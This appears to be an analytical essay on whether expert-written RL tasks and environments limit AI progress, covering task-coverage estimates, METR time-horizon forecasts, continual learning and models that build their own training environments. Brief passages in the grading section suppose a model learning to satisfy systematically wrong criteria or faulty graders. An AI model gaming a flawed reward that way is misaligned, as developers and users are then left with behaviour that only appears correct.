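An example from Mechanize supports his claim about mistakes, even within programming. Its GBA Eval gives a model 24 hours to write an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. The model can check its emulator's output for any input against a perfect emulator at any time. Yang reports that most models only checked that a game started. The more sophisticated ones, such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, pressed a button to get past the start menu, but none played the game. Their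 emulators usually started games well and then failed during play, which the models had not tested.

How much damage bad criteria do depends on the kind of error. Suppose that a grader gives the right verdict with probability q and errs at random. A good attempt passes with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q, so the average difference in score that training can use is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

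This is 0.8 for a grader that is right 90% of the time, 0.5 at 75% and zero at 50%. Foody guesses that when a model writes criteria for its own mistakes, half of the criteria are right. If the rest are irrelevant, the right ones still provide some signal, and more attempts can average out the noise. If the wrong criteria all err in the same direction, more attempts make things worse because the model learns to satisfy them. Foody gave no measurements, so we can't tell from his guess which case applies.

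He also assumes that a grader must be more capable than the model it grades, but having better information may be enough. A program that plants a bug can record where it is, even if the program could not have found it. Similarly, a model that invents a company's accounts can record the hidden error that another copy of the model must find. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one. Neither possibility requires a human expert, although how well model-written graders work in practice is a separate question.

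If Foody is right that graders must be more able than the model they grade, his argument also implies a limit on his business. Once a model surpasses the best lawyers at some kind of legal work, lawyers cannot grade it reliably either, and hiring more of them would not help.

### How much work there is to cover

Foody also bases his case that people set the pace on the variety of work people do. To automate everything people do on a laptop, he says, developers must cover every kind of workplace, application and task in the economy. Most people he asks say that 60–70% of their tasks involve dealing with others, but he estimates that about 1% of evaluations measure this.

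Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with O*NET, a database of American occupations and their tasks. The benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, about 5%. Only 208 of 923 occupations have a task with five or more benchmark questions. Coverage extends to 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners.

The map includes only public benchmarks that models have not yet mastered, so these figures do not measure what developers have trained on. Many occupations also involve physical work that office software cannot reproduce. The figures still give a rough idea of the scale. If each of the 18,797 tasks needed 100 training tasks, a number invented for illustration, developers would need about 1.9 million. At 50,000 a month, the largest order Foody mentioned, that would take just over three years. This estimate assumes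 that training on one task never helps with another. If it often does, people may never need to write tasks for most of the gaps on Mercor's map.

### People who hold the view without selling tasks

Barber and Denain give the clearest support for this view from outside the companies that supply tasks. They call task-making a key bottleneck and warn that more computing risks going to waste without good tasks. They also cite Kevin Lu, who has argued that expanding the supply of environments is one of the main challenges for continued progress. A researcher at one of the newer AI developers told them that it was hard to find people to oversee the work, to motivate contractors and to make sure they weren't simply using a language model. AI developers buy tasks, so they have no reason to exaggerate their value. But the researcher described a shortage of good management more than of the tacit knowledge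 that Mechanize emphasises.

Greenblatt wrote his post, which Redwood Research also published, in reply to people who believed that RL had so far relied on poor environments because good ones were hard to get quickly. They expected performance to jump, possibly quite soon, once developers had better environments.

Reed doesn't sell tasks either, and he shares the central premise that models become good at what they practise. He quotes the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang, who says that capabilities used to arrive in bundles as models grew, but "now we put in the work to unlock each one". But Reed doubts that experts can write down everything a model needs to practise. For example, nobody knows whether customers will want a product until it is on sale. He therefore expects progress outside programming to depend much more on how quickly businesses put models to work and share the results than on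 how fast anyone can write tasks.

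## The view that task-writing is already counted in the trend

Greenblatt agrees with the people he was answering that environments will improve a lot, and expects this to drive much of the progress over the next year or two. But he thinks developers were already improving their environments in 2024 and 2025, and that this is partly why progress was so fast then. On this view, further improvements keep progress at about its usual rate.

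### Why a large advance may leave the trend unchanged

Several measures of AI capability have risen fairly steadily for years. Greenblatt argues that such a steady trend is the sum of many hard-won advances, and that progress would have slowed without them. Suppose the usual rate comes from four advances a year, each worth three months of progress. If a developer's fourth advance this year is a better set of environments, the developer progresses only at the usual rate.

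Each advance still looks enormous to the people who make it. In 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and some observers inferred that the company had found a much better way to check answers. Greenblatt guessed that the advance was real but equal to less than three months of progress in software engineering.

He accepts that the trend can break, and counts perhaps two massive breaks in about 20 years. One was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that showed what large neural networks could do. The other was the growth of pretraining that began with GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT language models. This suggests one break every ten years, though he has some sympathy for estimates of seven or twenty. If breaks arrive at random, the chance of at least one within three years is 26% at a rate of one every ten years, 35% at one every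 seven, and 14% at one every twenty. His view therefore leaves a fair amount of room for another break, but he doubts that better environments will cause it.

### Late investment, self-built environments and failed runs

Greenblatt considers several reasons why he might be wrong. One is that developers may have only recently started to take environment quality seriously, so that most of the benefit is still to come. He replies that developers are taking the people and money for environments from other work that was nearly as useful. If a team's old project would have produced ten units of progress and its new one produces twelve, the developer gains only two. Developers reallocate effort like this all the time, and the trend already reflects it.

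This reply assumes that developers notice good opportunities quickly. One reader of Greenblatt's post compared that assumption to the theory that market prices already reflect everything investors know, and doubted that it applies to companies short of people and ways to test ideas. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic took about a year and a half to match OpenAI's early chatbots, and Google took more than two years. At that pace, developers might not do RL well until 2026 or 2027. Greenblatt accepts that a large unused gain is possible but sees little public evidence for one. However, developers keep their training methods secret, so public evidence would probably be scarce whether or not such a gain exists.

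Models might also soon cross a threshold and start building high-quality environments for themselves. Greenblatt expects no sharp threshold, because models will help people build mediocre environments long before they can build good ones alone. But a gradual rise in ability can still produce a sudden rise in output. As long as a person has to check every environment, the number of checkers limits how many environments a developer can use. If the environments models build became good enough to use unchecked, that limit would disappear all at once.

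Developers may also be wasting much of their computing power on badly run training, and fixing the mistakes would then speed up progress. Greenblatt expects such mistakes to continue, because developers keep moving to larger and unfamiliar computer clusters. But he argues that there is a limit to how much they can waste. A developer that lost more than three-quarters of its computing power to errors would do better to train at a quarter of the size, where it knows what it is doing. Avoiding the errors would therefore gain at most a factor of four in computing power, or about half a year of progress. This argument applies to errors that a developer can see, but a smaller run would not fix a faulty grader that teaches the wrong behaviour unnoticed.

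### What a billion dollars buys

Greenblatt does think developers can afford far better environments. He estimated that OpenAI would spend around $30 billion in 2025 and Anthropic perhaps $6 billion. A twentieth of that would be $1.5 billion and $300 million, so he took $1 billion as a plausible budget for environments. In his usage an environment includes its task:

| Price of each environment | Number that $1 billion buys |
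|---|---|
| $100, about an hour of a software engineer's time | 10 million |
| $1,000 | 1 million |
| $10,000 | 100,000 |

Builders can also make environments in batches, so a week of design work yields many variants. A developer can then put a lot of expert labour into each batch without paying much per environment.

At $100 an hour, $1 billion buys 10 million hours of work. Foody's figure for Mercor's experts comes to the same total over a year, so one supplier has reached the scale of labour that Greenblatt imagined, although its hours include evaluations and other data.

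Greenblatt still expects the supply of human-made environments to grow more slowly than purchases of computing. Much of the improvement may come from learning how to make better environments for the same money. He suspects that this knowledge becomes outdated faster than other advances, since what teaches today's models may not teach models several years from now. Slow growth in supply supports his prediction because it spreads the benefit of better environments over years. But it could also pull progress below the trend if computing grows so much faster than the supply of good tasks that developers cannot use it well.

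### When models might build environments alone

In a footnote, Greenblatt guesses what a model would need to build good environments mostly by itself, with people only making suggestions. He thinks engineers need a few days to make a high-quality new class of environments, so a model would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours. This means it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours of work. He expected models to reach this "in maybe like 3 years", or around September 2028.

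METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known estimates of time horizons. In December 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 27 minutes, about the same as older models', according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Going from 27 minutes to 24 hours takes 5.7 doublings, so Greenblatt's three years allowed roughly six months per doubling.

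Progress has since been faster. METR's best 80% figure in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes, and three more doublings would bring it to just over 24 hours. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, models would reach 24 hours around May 2027, about 16 months before Greenblatt's date.

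The extrapolation assumes, to begin with, that METR can measure the 80% horizon well. METR fits a curve to each model's results and reads off the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.5, h was 289 minutes and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.59. With a β of 1, the 80% horizon would have been 72 minutes. An 80% horizon can therefore rise because a model handles longer tasks or because it fails less often on short ones, and only the first clearly helps with a job that takes days.

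Long tasks are also scarce in METR's suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. That range covers 3.7 doublings, more than the three that the forecast depends on. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the suite in use that month could not have confirmed a 24-hour horizon.

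Doublings of the time horizon may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for models, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, 27 minutes, was near the top of this range. 80% horizons may therefore grow more slowly from now on than they did before.

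A larger problem is that METR's hours may not correspond to the hours in Greenblatt's guess. METR times people who are new to the project, such as a recent hire or a freelance contractor. Ramez Naam (2026) writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that someone who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. If experienced environment builders need 24 hours, newcomers might need 240, and the model would have to reach 240 hours on METR's measure.

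Naam also compares METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. In those figures, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He raises OpenAI's number to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. The table shows how much the date depends on these choices. The seven-month column uses METR's slower long-run rate.

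| Starting 80% horizon | Target | Doublings | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 3 h 6 min | 24 hours | 3.0 | May 2027 | early 2028 |
| METR's tasks, 3 h 6 min | 240 hours | 6.3 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| Work inside OpenAI, 16 min | 24 hours | 6.5 | late 2028 | mid-2030 |
| Work inside Google, 9 min | 24 hours | 7.3 | early 2029 | late 2030 |

Even the later dates may be too early for real work, since Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The 240-hour target is also a problem because it amounts to six working weeks, and *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending METR's lines much past one work-month.

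*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to environment-building, from METR's November 2026 update. METR's researchers asked models to design new evaluations and then scored the designs. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. An evaluation has the same parts as a training task, so this is evidence that a model can complete long software tasks and still choose poor tests. It isn't conclusive, because METR's researchers want evaluations that reveal something new about the best models, and an ordinary training task can be useful without doing that.

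Greenblatt has become less certain that his threshold measures the right thing. In spring 2026 he wrote, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, that public models could probably complete, about half the time, software projects that take people between a month and several years, but only if the work is easy to check and needs few new ideas. He was unsure whether building RL environments qualifies, because it is hard to tell whether an environment is reasonable and unclear how much harm a batch of flawed ones does. He also found models especially good at copying existing software. Models may therefore be able to build a replica of Slack well before they can choose the tasks to set in it and decide how to score them.

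### How the 2026 record fits

If Greenblatt is right, developers can spend much more on environments without changing the overall rate of progress. People who expected a jump from good environments predicted acceleration, while others predicted a slowdown. One commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that the faster progress of 2024 and 2025 was a one-time gain from RL catching up with pretraining in scale. *METR time horizons* describes a scenario in which progress returns to its older, slower rate by 2027.

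The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen at a fairly steady rate. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with 14 to 15 in Epoch's estimates for the period since 2024. Suppliers' sales of tasks grew quickly over the same months, so the steady rise in the index fits Greenblatt's prediction.

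The steady trend also fits the view that experts set the pace of progress, provided that their output grew steadily. Greenblatt agrees that progress would have slowed without better environments, so the trend alone doesn't show how much task-writers' work matters. A better test would compare developers that had the same computing and staff but spent very different amounts on environments. No developer seems to have published such a comparison.

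The result also depends on where the trend starts. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves fit four measures of progress. On three, including the capabilities index and METR's horizons, the best fit showed faster improvement, by two to three times, for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers began to use RL much more heavily around the same time, so a new way of using tasks may already have changed the trend once. Greenblatt calls the effect of RL somewhat above trend but not a massive break. The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that developers had not trained for this setting, but Epoch also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

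Evidence from inside Anthropic is harder to reconcile with a steady rate. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's data, including scores for three unreleased models, as Luisa Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Part of the gain may be Anthropic catching up with its rivals, as Naam argues. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's evidence from the public version.

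METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. It thinks new data might have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted, which supports Greenblatt's narrower claim that better environments alone would not break the trend. By spring 2026 he had already changed his forecast to expect faster progress than in 2025. His reasons included a large increase in training compute, probably for pretraining, and better software for directing models on long projects. He did not cite better environments, though models' results had led him to think RL works better than he had believed.

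However, building environments is part of AI research. One reader of Greenblatt's 2025 post guessed that data and environments make up about a third of that research. Some of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI's help with research could therefore come from models building training tasks.

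## The view that models need written tasks because they cannot yet learn on the job

A new accountant learns her employer's expense software during her first weeks, from a colleague's remarks and her own mistakes. To teach models such software, developers build copies of it with hundreds of scored exercises. Some people take this as a sign that models cannot learn from ordinary work. If they are right, writing tasks faster would only partly help, because the real obstacle is how models learn.

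### How much of AI progress comes from data

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in computing power and "algorithmic progress", meaning the progress that this growth does not explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that a large fraction of algorithmic progress comes from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also counts better data as part of it, and says the term is probably a bit of a misnomer.

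Millidge, an AI researcher, writes that Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's newer Qwen3, both open models, have practically identical architectures and training set-ups, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes this almost entirely to its training data, which are more plentiful and much closer to the skills that benchmarks measure. He likens the change to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. A child drilled for an exam since birth will outscore an equally gifted child who has never seen one. Llama 2 would probably still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which benchmarks don't include.

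He gives no measurements and calls his case "theoretically just vibes", but he did propose testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same computing power. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a similar experiment on a small scale. The researchers combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, then scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Newer data reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15 over six years, or 1.57 a year. Multiplying the two separate factors would give 44, so the gains seem to overlap.

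The researchers warn that careful filtering of data may matter less for large models, and that many improvements in model design only help at scale. Most of the text collections were filtered versions of the same web crawl, and the experiment did not include material that experts wrote for training, so the result supports Millidge's claim about data but not the further claim that paid experts drove the progress. A guest on Patel's podcast drew a similar distinction between paying people to make individual examples and researching better ways to produce data. The guest guessed that progress would be less than 25% slower if each company spent only about $100 million a year on individual examples.

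### What so much practice implies

Millidge compares today's expert-written data to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that applied rules that engineers wrote with specialists. Experts now supply worked examples instead of rules, and developers train models to reproduce the reasoning in them. He infers that models still lack "the critical core of learning that an actual AGI must possess". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He argues that covering every human skill this way would be slow and very expensive, and he doubts that it would suddenly lead to superintelligence. Even so, he moved his forecast only slightly later.

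The amount of practice that models need is better evidence that they cannot yet learn on the job than the amount developers spend on it. Airlines also pay for expensive simulators, even though pilots learn in the cockpit too. Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and a million at 200 trillion. In his terms, models have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need far more examples than people do to become competent at something.

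Larger models learn more from each example, but Patel argues that size can't close the gap. He relies on DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which described a model's prediction error, or loss, with this formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. At the best balance of size and data, the published constants make the size term about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. With β = 0.28, that model would need about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)). Patel rounds this to ten, which is still a tiny part of a gap he puts at thousands to millions. He also rejects the idea that evolution gave people the equivalent of a model's training. The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store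 a leading model's terabytes of weights, so evolution more likely found a better way to learn.

### Patel's dilemma

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes Millidge and turns his inference into a dilemma. It is aimed at people who expect AGI within a few years and also expect training on written tasks to produce it. By AGI, Patel means something like a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

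1. Either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, or they will not.
2. If they will, building practice for each skill in advance is pointless.
3. If they will not, AGI is not near.
4. Therefore, either the pre-built practice is pointless or AGI is not near.

Patel illustrates the problem with a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and a model could easily be trained for it. Patel thinks this reply misses why people are useful. The biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and the next small task will be specific to the laboratory too. An employee learns each task from a few remarks and some experience, while a developer would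 have to build a new training set every time.

Patel expects learning on the job to arrive gradually, whereas the dilemma treats it as something models either have or lack. He compares it to in-context learning, a model's ability to use examples and instructions in the text it is processing. GPT-3 made that ability famous in 2020, and developers are still improving it. In December 2025, he expected early forms of learning on the job within a year and human-level learning after another five to ten years. An early form would make some written tasks unnecessary, but developers would still need others.

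### Teaching a skill once and copying it

Premise 2 overlooks the savings from copying. A developer can teach a model to use a spreadsheet once and give the skill to every customer, while a model that learned on the job might have to learn it again in each office. Suppose that teaching a skill in advance costs F, that learning it in one workplace costs c, and that n workplaces need it. Teaching it in advance is cheaper if

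F < n × c

If teaching a model a skill in advance cost $1 million and learning it on the job cost $10 per workplace (both figures are invented), a skill that 10 million workplaces need would cost $100 million to learn separately. Only one laboratory needs the skill of reading the macrophage slides. If 100 training tasks at $200 each were enough to teach it, the laboratory would have to spend $20,000 to replace a few hours of instruction.

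Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals. In his 2026 essay he adds that developers can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training and still profit, because they spread the cost over billions of sessions. But he argues that people underestimate how much of most jobs depends on knowledge specific to one company. So premise 2 is false for widely shared skills but may be true for those specific to one company.

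Practice on written tasks might also teach models how to learn. Dwarkesh Patel's essay about learning on the job describes this as the bet that AI developers are now making. A model trained in thousands of environments may learn to orient itself in unfamiliar work, try different approaches and recover from errors. If its context window (the text it can process at once) could hold six months of work, it might master a job without any change to its weights.

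Patel doubts that this will be practical, partly because of memory. Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for every token in its context, so a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes. Its weights hold only about 0.075 bits per training token, some 35 million times less. Newer designs store context more compactly, and he does not think model architecture is the main obstacle. He also objects that the model loses what it learned in a session unless developers find a way to put it into the weights.

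### Automating AI research first

AGI could be near even if today's models never learn on the job. Training on written tasks might make models good enough at AI research to discover better ways of learning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, made this argument in a 2025 comment that Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* reproduces. He and Dwarkesh Patel roughly agreed on when models would do long computer tasks. But Patel gave even odds that models would learn on the job as well as people by 2032, while Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo expected automated coding to speed up research, so that a discovery otherwise due in 2032 would come years earlier.

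Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century, and he thinks that running millions of copies would not help. But people have designed aircraft without being able to fly, so a model might discover a learning method that it does not use itself. AI research also allows repeated trials. Greenblatt, cited in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, says that automated researchers could train models on different collections of data, compare the results, and so find many improvements like those made to training data in the past. This would not require them to learn quickly from a few examples.

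Patel also cites what developers buy as evidence. A model meant to automate AI research doesn't need a consultant's skill at making slides, so he infers that developers expect models to remain poor at learning such skills by themselves. But developers may simply want the revenue, which pays for more computing. Patel's 2026 essay acknowledges that there is a lot of money in teaching models common office work. It also leaves open whether automated researchers could find a more efficient way to learn, a possibility he had all but dismissed six months earlier.

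*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, explains that a learning method found inside a data centre might work elsewhere because learning methods often carry over to new subjects even when the skills they produce do not. For example, a network trained to play chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero, the learning method behind DeepMind's game-playing programs, mastered both games. Forethought therefore expects automated researchers to find methods at least as sample-efficient as human learning.

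It also concedes that a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Code is abundant, but there are few records of how good researchers choose which ideas to pursue. If training on one part of research does little to improve a model at the others, developers may have to build training tasks for most of them. They would then still need a great many written tasks to train the AI researchers that could make such tasks unnecessary.

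In a comment on Patel's earlier essay that Mowshowitz also reproduces, Greenblatt expects AI research to be fully automated before models match the best people at learning on the job. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, while developers would soon use 10^27 in a single training run, about 3,000 times as many. A model that learned as efficiently as a person from that much computation would be vastly superhuman. Human-level learning is therefore a much more demanding standard than premise 3 suggests, and models could transform research without meeting it.

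### Automating jobs without human-like learning

A commenter who replied to Millidge on the forum LessWrong questioned whether automation needs human-like learning. Developers already identify valuable skills that models lack, build practice for those skills and include it in the next large training run. The commenter wrote that repeating these steps might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if the models remained far less efficient learners than people.

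The commenter gave two reasons why this might go faster than it sounds. Models already improve at some things that nobody trained them to do, such as Claude at the game Pokémon, so each new skill may need less practice than the one before. Models are also taking over some of the work of building practice tasks. The company as a whole could then count as a fast learner, even though it needs a huge number of examples. In two years, developers took models through a range of mathematical skill that takes a person several times as long to cover. The commenter was unsure whether this hypothesis or Millidge's was closer to the truth, and wished somebody would calculate what it would cost to train models for every major job the way they are now trained for mathematics and coding.

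The O*NET database of occupations gives a rough starting point for estimating the cost. At $2,000 per training task, 100 for every task O*NET lists would cost about $3.8 billion, and 1,000 would cost $38 billion. The number of training tasks needed is a guess, but on these assumptions a few large companies could pay to cover the whole list over several years.

Patel's objection concerns the work that such a list leaves out. He says people do a hundred things a day that need judgement and knowledge picked up on the job, and that these vary by person and by day. For example, O*NET may include examining slides, but it can't list how a particular laboratory stains them. Another LessWrong commenter objected that a long project is more than a set of tasks, so a model that could do every part might still fail to manage the whole.

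Some work also can't be practised in a data centre. Patel's 2026 essay on learning on the job calls a skill "grindable" if a model can practise it in many parallel attempts on an exact, repeatable copy of the situation. Coding is grindable, but winning a court case or an election is not, because the result may take months or years and nobody can rerun the same election a thousand times to find out which decision mattered.

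Mowshowitz thinks work is often easier to divide into parts than Patel suggests. Preparing a tax return can take hours, but it consists of finding receipts, classifying expenses and filling in forms. A developer can check each of these steps separately. The same is true of much of a lawyer's drafting and research, though probably not of persuading a jury. Building training tasks for one skill after another may therefore automate a large share of many jobs and still leave people in most of them.

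### Learning on the job in 2026

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience, but researchers use the term for very different things. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) includes both changes to a model's weights and changes to the software around it, such as saved notes and instructions. Users today mostly see the second kind. Coding assistants such as Codex, Cursor and Claude Code can condense a long session into a summary, which lets the work continue but loses detail. Patel complained in 2025 that Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

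A model's weights usually stay fixed between releases. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers update them centrally every few weeks or months rather than after each conversation. Patel describes one exception, Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and learns from whether they accept them. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, but it learns the same thing for all users. One user generates too little data for a product to learn different things for different users by changing its weights, and Patel knew of no product that did so.

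Saved notes can measurably improve a model's work. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), researchers gave models an external memory and recorded whether each task succeeded and any later corrections. Mistral Large then succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a system that looked up information in a fixed collection of documents. The models also completed 22 of the 84 tasks they had previously failed, or about 26%. One model's memory helped another, so a company could share what one assistant had learned with the rest. The feedback came from the work itself, so nobody had to write practice tasks, though something still had to judge the results.

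*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies coding assistants that revise written descriptions of their skills while their weights stay fixed. To keep its gains, an assistant has to decide which skill applies to each task. The paper also checks whether improvement on one kind of task affects performance on others. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes give a model information without making it more intelligent, and that intelligence improves only when the next model arrives. Patel makes the same point in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. He imagines a series of saxophone students who each try the instrument for the first time after reading the previous student's notes, and none of them learns to play, however many notes they pass on. The analogy fits skills that are hard to put into words better than it fits the macrophage slides, where a few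 labelled pictures in a model's notes might help a lot.

Changing a network's weights to teach it something new may make it lose an older skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or gradually make it worse at learning anything. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that neither problem is universal and that common training techniques reduce the loss of learning ability. Reinforcement learning also seems to reduce forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, reports that models forget less when they train on their own attempts than when they train on material from elsewhere.

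Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, built a system that updates a model's weights while it is in use. The model meets each situation only once, as in real work, but the system saves its attempts and trains on them repeatedly. This model carried more over to later situations and forgot less than one that kept its experience in context. This is early evidence, because they tested only one adversarial task. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared methods under several kinds of change. Compressing the context saved compute but did little to help models learn new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use worked best for keeping up with changed facts, but it was sensitive to errors in the scores used for training. A model that learned on the job might therefore need fewer written tasks but still depend on reliable graders.

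Patel describes a method called on-policy self-distillation, which doesn't need a separate grader. After a long session, the developer trains the model to make the same predictions without the session's text as it makes when it has the text. This moves what the model learned during the session, including any mistakes, into its weights.

Opinions differ on how soon such methods will be good enough. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shares Patel's view that the problem is a major obstacle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its researcher Sholto Douglas expected it to be manageable, and Douglas expected progress in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that models may be able to learn by updating their weights sooner than most people assume. The 2026 experiments show progress on particular tasks, but none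 shows a model learning a whole job from a few weeks of work, as a new employee does.

In Patel's most speculative proposal, which he calls dreaming, a model would build a simulation of the work it had just seen, practise in it and then update its weights. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, already does something similar on a small scale. Patel says it would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after two hours of play each, because it practises many imagined games for every real step. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, but a model that could do it would be writing its own training tasks.

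## The view that models will write their own tasks

Models can already build simple versions of the practice worlds that Patel imagines, because the instructions, databases, programs and tests involved all consist of text or code. If models can also check their work by running it, the supply of tasks will depend on computing power rather than on how many experts a developer can hire. The shortage that Mechanize and Foody describe would then be temporary. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), a study from Amazon, concludes that the construction of environments "can itself be automated".

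A synthetic environment is one whose tasks and graders are mostly written by a model. Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds in their survey. In the first, a model writes a program that serves as the environment. In the second, a neural network serves as the environment by predicting how the world would respond to each action. The studies below use programs, which respond the same way every time and don't require running a model at every step.

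### Building a world from a description

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, built Agent World Model, software that leads a language model through the stages of creating a small online service. For an online shop, the stages might go like this:

1. Scenario: starting from 100 names of popular websites, the model describes new services, one of which is the shop. Filters keep services that store and change records, remove near-duplicates and limit the most common categories.
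2. Tasks: the model writes ten requests that a user might make, such as changing the address on an order that has not yet shipped.
3. Database: the model designs the tables that these requests need and fills them with sample records, including at least one unshipped order.
4. Code: the model lists the operations that the requests need, such as finding an order or changing an address, and then writes a program for them.
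5. Checks: for each task, the model writes code that compares the database before and after an attempt.

Each stage determines what the next one must contain. A model that designed the database first might leave out whether an order has shipped, which would make the address task impossible. The software also runs each new piece of code and returns any error message to the model, which has up to five chances to fix the code. During training, another model reads the database comparison and a record of the attempt, and decides whether the attempt succeeded.

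GPT-5 wrote 1,000 environments this way, with ten tasks each. The environments averaged about 2,000 lines of code and 35 operations. The cost was $57 per 100 samples. If a sample means one environment, the whole set cost roughly $570, or about six cents a task.

Wang and colleagues then trained three open Qwen3 models on 526 of the environments and tested them on other researchers' benchmarks. The middle-sized model, with 8 billion weights, improved from 53.8 to 65.9 on a test of calling software functions, from 26.4 to 33.5 on customer service, and from 6.7 to 11.2 on real online services. Most of the improvement on the first test came from easy questions that needed few function calls, where the score rose by 26.7 points. It rose by 1.1 points on questions that needed the most calls. The training seems to have taught the model to use tools correctly more than to plan long pieces of work.

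The number of environments also mattered. The smallest model got much worse after training on only ten environments, probably because it learned their peculiarities. It improved with 100, and more with 526.

Models can also copy services that already exist. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) gave GPT-5.2 screenshots of 149 websites. The model rebuilt each site with a working database, tested the copy in a browser and fixed the faults it found. A copy took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, including its tasks, whereas Kourabi and Patel put the price of a commercial copy at about $20,000. The two kinds of copy are probably not equivalent, since screenshots show little about how a site behaves in unusual cases. When four graduate students tried a sample of the GPT-5.2 copies, the search function worked 81% of the time.

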